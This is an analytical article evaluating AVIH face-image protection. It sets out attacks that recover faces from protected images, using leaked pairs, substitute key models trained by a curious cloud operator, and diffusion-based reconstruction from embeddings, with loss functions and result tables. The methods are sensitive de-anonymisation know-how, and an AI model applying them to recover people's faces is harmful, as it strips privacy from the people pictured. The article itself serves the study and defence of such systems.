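In their most demanding test, Su and colleagues assumed that many originals had leaked along with their protected versions. They protected the whole gallery with one key model and trained a new network on the resulting pairs to turn protected images back into photographs. They tested it on protected images of the 12 people who were not in the gallery. The network recovered these faces if the images were protected with the same key model as the training pairs, but not if they were protected with a different one. They published sample pictures as evidence,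 but no success rate.

They propose changing key models more often. But except where they say otherwise, their experiments use one key model for the entire dataset, the arrangement that failed this test. An attacker might also obtain pairs without a leak. If a staff photograph is on the company's website, the attacker can use the service model to find the matching protected image, because the two embeddings will be almost identical. Changing the key model also does not protect images that an attacker has already copied.

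### An attack that needs no originals

Jang and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker does not need pairs. Their attacker is a cloud operator who runs the service honestly but is curious about the faces. The operator has the protected gallery, the service model and a public collection of other people's photographs, and uses them to train a substitute key model $a$, which turns a protected image $x'$ into a picture $a(x')$.

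With no originals to compare these pictures with, the operator relies on two indirect checks. The service model should extract the same features from the picture as from the protected image, and the picture should look like a real face. A discriminator $D$, trained at the same time, estimates the probability that a picture came from the substitute and not from a camera. The substitute learns to minimise the average of

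$$\lambda\, L_{\text{id}}\big(f_s(a(x')),\, f_s(x')\big) + \log D(a(x'))$$

where $L_{\text{id}}$ measures the difference in features and the weight $\lambda$ is 30.

The feature check would not be enough on its own, because a huge number of images share almost the same embedding and most of them don't look like faces. Type I attacks are possible for the same reason. A substitute that copied its input would pass the check, because the protected image already has the right features. Jang and colleagues describe this problem as overfitting, meaning that the substitute satisfies the check without learning to recover faces.

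They add two constraints to prevent this. The discriminator rules out pictures that don't look like photographs. They also randomly mirror and slightly shift the images during training, which makes the feature check harder to pass. A small shift doesn't change whose face it is, but it is more likely to disrupt noise fitted to one exact arrangement of pixels. Each additional image with the same key also helps the attacker, because a single substitute has to work for all of them.

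### Results

Jang and colleagues scored the recovered pictures with a larger version of AdaFace than the one under attack. This matters because a picture that merely exploited the service model's weaknesses would probably score badly on another network. They set the threshold at a false acceptance rate of 1%. The table gives the share of true matches that the recogniser then found, with the reported spread:

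| Images in the gallery | AgeDB-30 | LFW | CFP-FP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered, 1% share a key | 0.628 ± 0.058 | 0.612 ± 0.136 | 0.554 ± 0.054 |
| Recovered, 3% | 0.746 ± 0.043 | 0.825 ± 0.039 | 0.630 ± 0.018 |
| Recovered, 10% | 0.761 ± 0.254 | 0.737 ± 0.341 | 0.663 ± 0.039 |
| Recovered, 70% | 0.924 ± 0.011 | 0.970 ± 0.006 | 0.817 ± 0.019 |
| Recovered with the true key | 0.971 | 0.998 | 0.964 |
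| Originals | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.971 |
| Random faces | 0.215 | 0.036 | 0.590 |

AgeDB-30 tests recognition across large differences in age, and CFP-FP compares frontal views with profiles.

Jang and colleagues describe the percentages both as the share of gallery images with the same key and as the share of protected data that leaked. Each gallery had 2,000 images, 1,000 for training the substitute and 1,000 for testing it. The percentages are most likely shares of the 1,000 training images, or 10, 30, 100 and 700 images, because 70% of all 2,000 would be 1,400, more than the training half contains.

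The test images presumably had the same key, since a substitute for one key shouldn't work on another. So the "1%" row probably shows what an attacker can learn from ten images when many more share their key. The experiment didn't test a gallery where only ten images share a key, in which case the attacker would have to learn from the same ten he wanted to recover.

Even the smallest training set raised the match rate on AgeDB-30 far above that of random faces. With the same training set, recovered faces from CFP-FP had a lower match rate (0.554) than random ones (0.590), so there is no sign that the attack revealed anyone's identity there. With 700 training images, the attack clearly worked on all three collections.

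The scores of 21.5% and 59.0% for random faces are odd, because a random face should match only about 1% of the time at a false acceptance rate of 1%. Perhaps some of the scored comparisons didn't involve a replaced image. If so, a match rate of 0.628 doesn't mean that the attack recovered 62.8% of the faces, and the improvement over random faces is a better guide than the match rate.

The results at 10% vary so widely that some training runs probably failed, which would also explain why the LFW average is lower than at 3%. Such failures shouldn't reassure the gallery's owner much, because an attacker can repeat the training and keep the run whose pictures look best.

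The added constraints mattered most when the attacker had few images. On AgeDB-30 with the smallest training set, the match rate was 0.329 with neither constraint, about 0.52 with either one, and 0.628 with both. With the largest set, the match rate was already 0.860 without either constraint. The attack also did better on images protected for larger recognisers. With the smallest training set, the rate rose to 0.719 for a larger AdaFace and 0.709 for an equally large ArcFace.

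Jang and colleagues also attacked protected pictures of pedestrians and vehicles. Here the score is how often the best match was the right one:

| Images | 1% | 3% | 10% | 70% | Originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 1.5% | 14.7% | 42.9% | 77.2% | 91.2% |
| Vehicles | 2.0% | 5.2% | 19.5% | 52.0% | 90.0% |

The protected vehicle pictures scored 1.8% without any attack, so at 1% the attack on vehicles achieved practically nothing.

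Jang and colleagues describe the faces recovered at 1% as blurred, distorted and difficult to recognise, and say that facial features become easier to make out at 3%. They call the quality at 3% comparable to that of the true key model, but the mean squared error on AgeDB-30 was more than three times as high (0.071 against 0.022). They didn't ask people to identify the faces.

### One key for every image

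Jang and colleagues conclude that an attack can succeed if just 1% of the gallery shares a key model. Their results for CFP-FP, pedestrians and vehicles don't support this as a general rule. But their experiments show that AVIH is unsafe against a curious cloud provider when hundreds of faces share a key, and Su and colleagues used one key for a gallery of 12,878.

If every image had its own key, an attacker would have no other examples to learn from. Jang and colleagues reject this approach as extremely inefficient, and a rough calculation supports them. At four bytes per weight, a key model takes up about 46 megabytes, while an uncompressed photograph of 112 by 112 pixels takes up about 38 kilobytes. Separate keys for 12,878 photographs would need 586 gigabytes of private storage, whereas the owner could store the original photographs privately in half a gigabyte.

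The 16 key models differed only in their starting weights, so an owner might be able to store the random number that generated those weights instead of the model itself, and retrain the model when necessary. The owner would have to train one network per photograph, and each retrained network would have to match the original almost exactly. The random number would also have to be long and unpredictable, because an attacker who knew the other settings could try likely values.

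Sharing each key among ten photographs would reduce the storage to about 59 gigabytes. But the attack had some success in the "1%" tests, which probably also used ten training images. As another defence, Jang and colleagues suggest giving each photograph its own small key image in addition to the shared key model. With the wrong key image, the model would produce a different natural-looking picture. They left this idea for future work.

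### Faces from embeddings

Even a perfect key for every image would not stop information from leaking through the embedding. The protected image's embedding stays close to the original's whichever key the owner used, and anyone with the service model can compute it. An embedding reveals who is in the gallery and contains enough information to reconstruct a similar face.

Early reconstructions were blurry, but generative models have made them realistic. Han, Li and Denzler (2026), in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, start with an existing diffusion model that generates a face from one recogniser's embedding. To attack a different recogniser, they run public photographs through both and train a small three-layer network to convert the second recogniser's embeddings into the first's, minimising the squared difference between the converted embedding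 and the correct one. The attacker must be able to query the recogniser under attack but doesn't need its weights.

Han and colleagues tested this on 1,000 people who were not in the conversion network's training data. They generated five faces from each embedding and checked whether four other recognisers matched them to the right person, again at a false acceptance rate of 1%. For two ordinary recognisers, the average success rates were 83.7% and 77.2%. Without the conversion network, the rates were below 8%.

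The attack worked about as well on three of four recognisers built to protect privacy, with rates of 83.1% to 84.4%. The rate was 67.6% on the fourth, MinusFace, which is the feature-subtraction method of Mi and colleagues. Han and colleagues explain that most such systems hide what the input image looks like but don't directly protect the embedding. AVIH also hides the image's appearance without directly protecting the embedding.

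*DiffUMI* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with random faces generated by a diffusion model, selects those whose embeddings are closest to the target's, and adjusts the noise that produced them to bring the embeddings closer still. This search could easily produce a new Type I example, a face that the attacked recogniser matches to the target but that looks like someone else. The team therefore also tested the results on other recognisers and asked people to judge whether the faces were the target's. When the attack had access to ArcFace's weights, 94.72% of the reconstructions for LFW counted as successful. Against privacy-preserving recognisers, the success rates on two face collections were between 84.42% and 92.87%.

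Neither team tested embeddings computed from AVIH images, but these are so close to the original images' embeddings that the attacks would probably work almost as well on them. The attacker may not need the whole embedding, since *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) cites earlier work that accurately reconstructed faces from only part of one.

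A reconstruction from an embedding has the right identity but doesn't reproduce the original photograph. Wang and colleagues state this as their aim. The recogniser has learned to ignore the background, lighting and much of the expression, so the embedding reveals little about them. Separate keys might still protect those details, but the owner of a portrait gallery mostly wanted to hide the faces.

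Some methods protect the embedding itself. SlerpFace, for example, rotates it towards random noise. The service would then have to compare embeddings in a new way, so the image owner would lose AVIH's advantage of working with an unchanged service. Han and colleagues also report that their attack can reconstruct faces from some protected embeddings.

### What encryption guarantees

Cryptographers define the security of an encryption method through a game. The attacker picks two photographs of the same size, the owner encrypts one of them at random, and the attacker guesses which. The method is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can do noticeably better than chance:

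$$\left|\Pr[\text{correct guess}] - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| \approx 0$$

In the usual version, the attacker may also ask the owner to encrypt any number of other photographs with the same key. Secure encryption must therefore withstand an attacker who has any number of pairs of original and encrypted photographs, the kind of pairs that defeated AVIH when images shared a key. Unlike the tests by Su and colleagues, which cover only the attacks they tried, this guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, though it rests on assumptions such as the difficulty of certain mathematical problems.

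An attacker who has the service model can almost always win this game against AVIH, unless the two photographs have nearly identical embeddings. He computes the protected image's embedding, compares it with those of the two photographs, and picks the closer one. No choice of key can prevent this, because the service model must be able to make the same comparison.

*Privacy Blur* (2025), a study of how to obscure sensitive parts of images before releasing them, distinguishes two kinds of attack. A reversal attack reconstructs some or all of the hidden content, while a discrimination attack only identifies which of a limited set of options an image came from. Secure encryption prevents both, but other methods can prevent reversal without preventing discrimination. Matching AVIH images to photographs of a company's staff is a discrimination attack.

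Homomorphic encryption keeps this guarantee because the embedding stays encrypted too, whereas AVIH has to give the server a usable embedding. But Han and colleagues note that using homomorphic encryption even just to protect embeddings takes a lot of computation and makes recognition worse.

### Newer hiding methods and attacks

*SIDeR*, by Bao and colleagues, makes natural-looking faces that must still match the original person, so their embeddings should leak identity just as AVIH's do. Each picture also contains the hidden original photograph, which an attacker could try to extract.

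*Your Secrets Are Showing* (2026) presents an attack on methods that hide one image inside another, including AIRPNet, a recent system for restoring damaged images without exposing them. The attack worked on AIRPNet without being adapted to it and revealed enough of the secret images to show what they depicted. An earlier detection method had recovered only rough outlines. This doesn't prove that the attack would work on *SIDeR*, which is a different system, but *SIDeR*'s hidden photographs would be an obvious next target.
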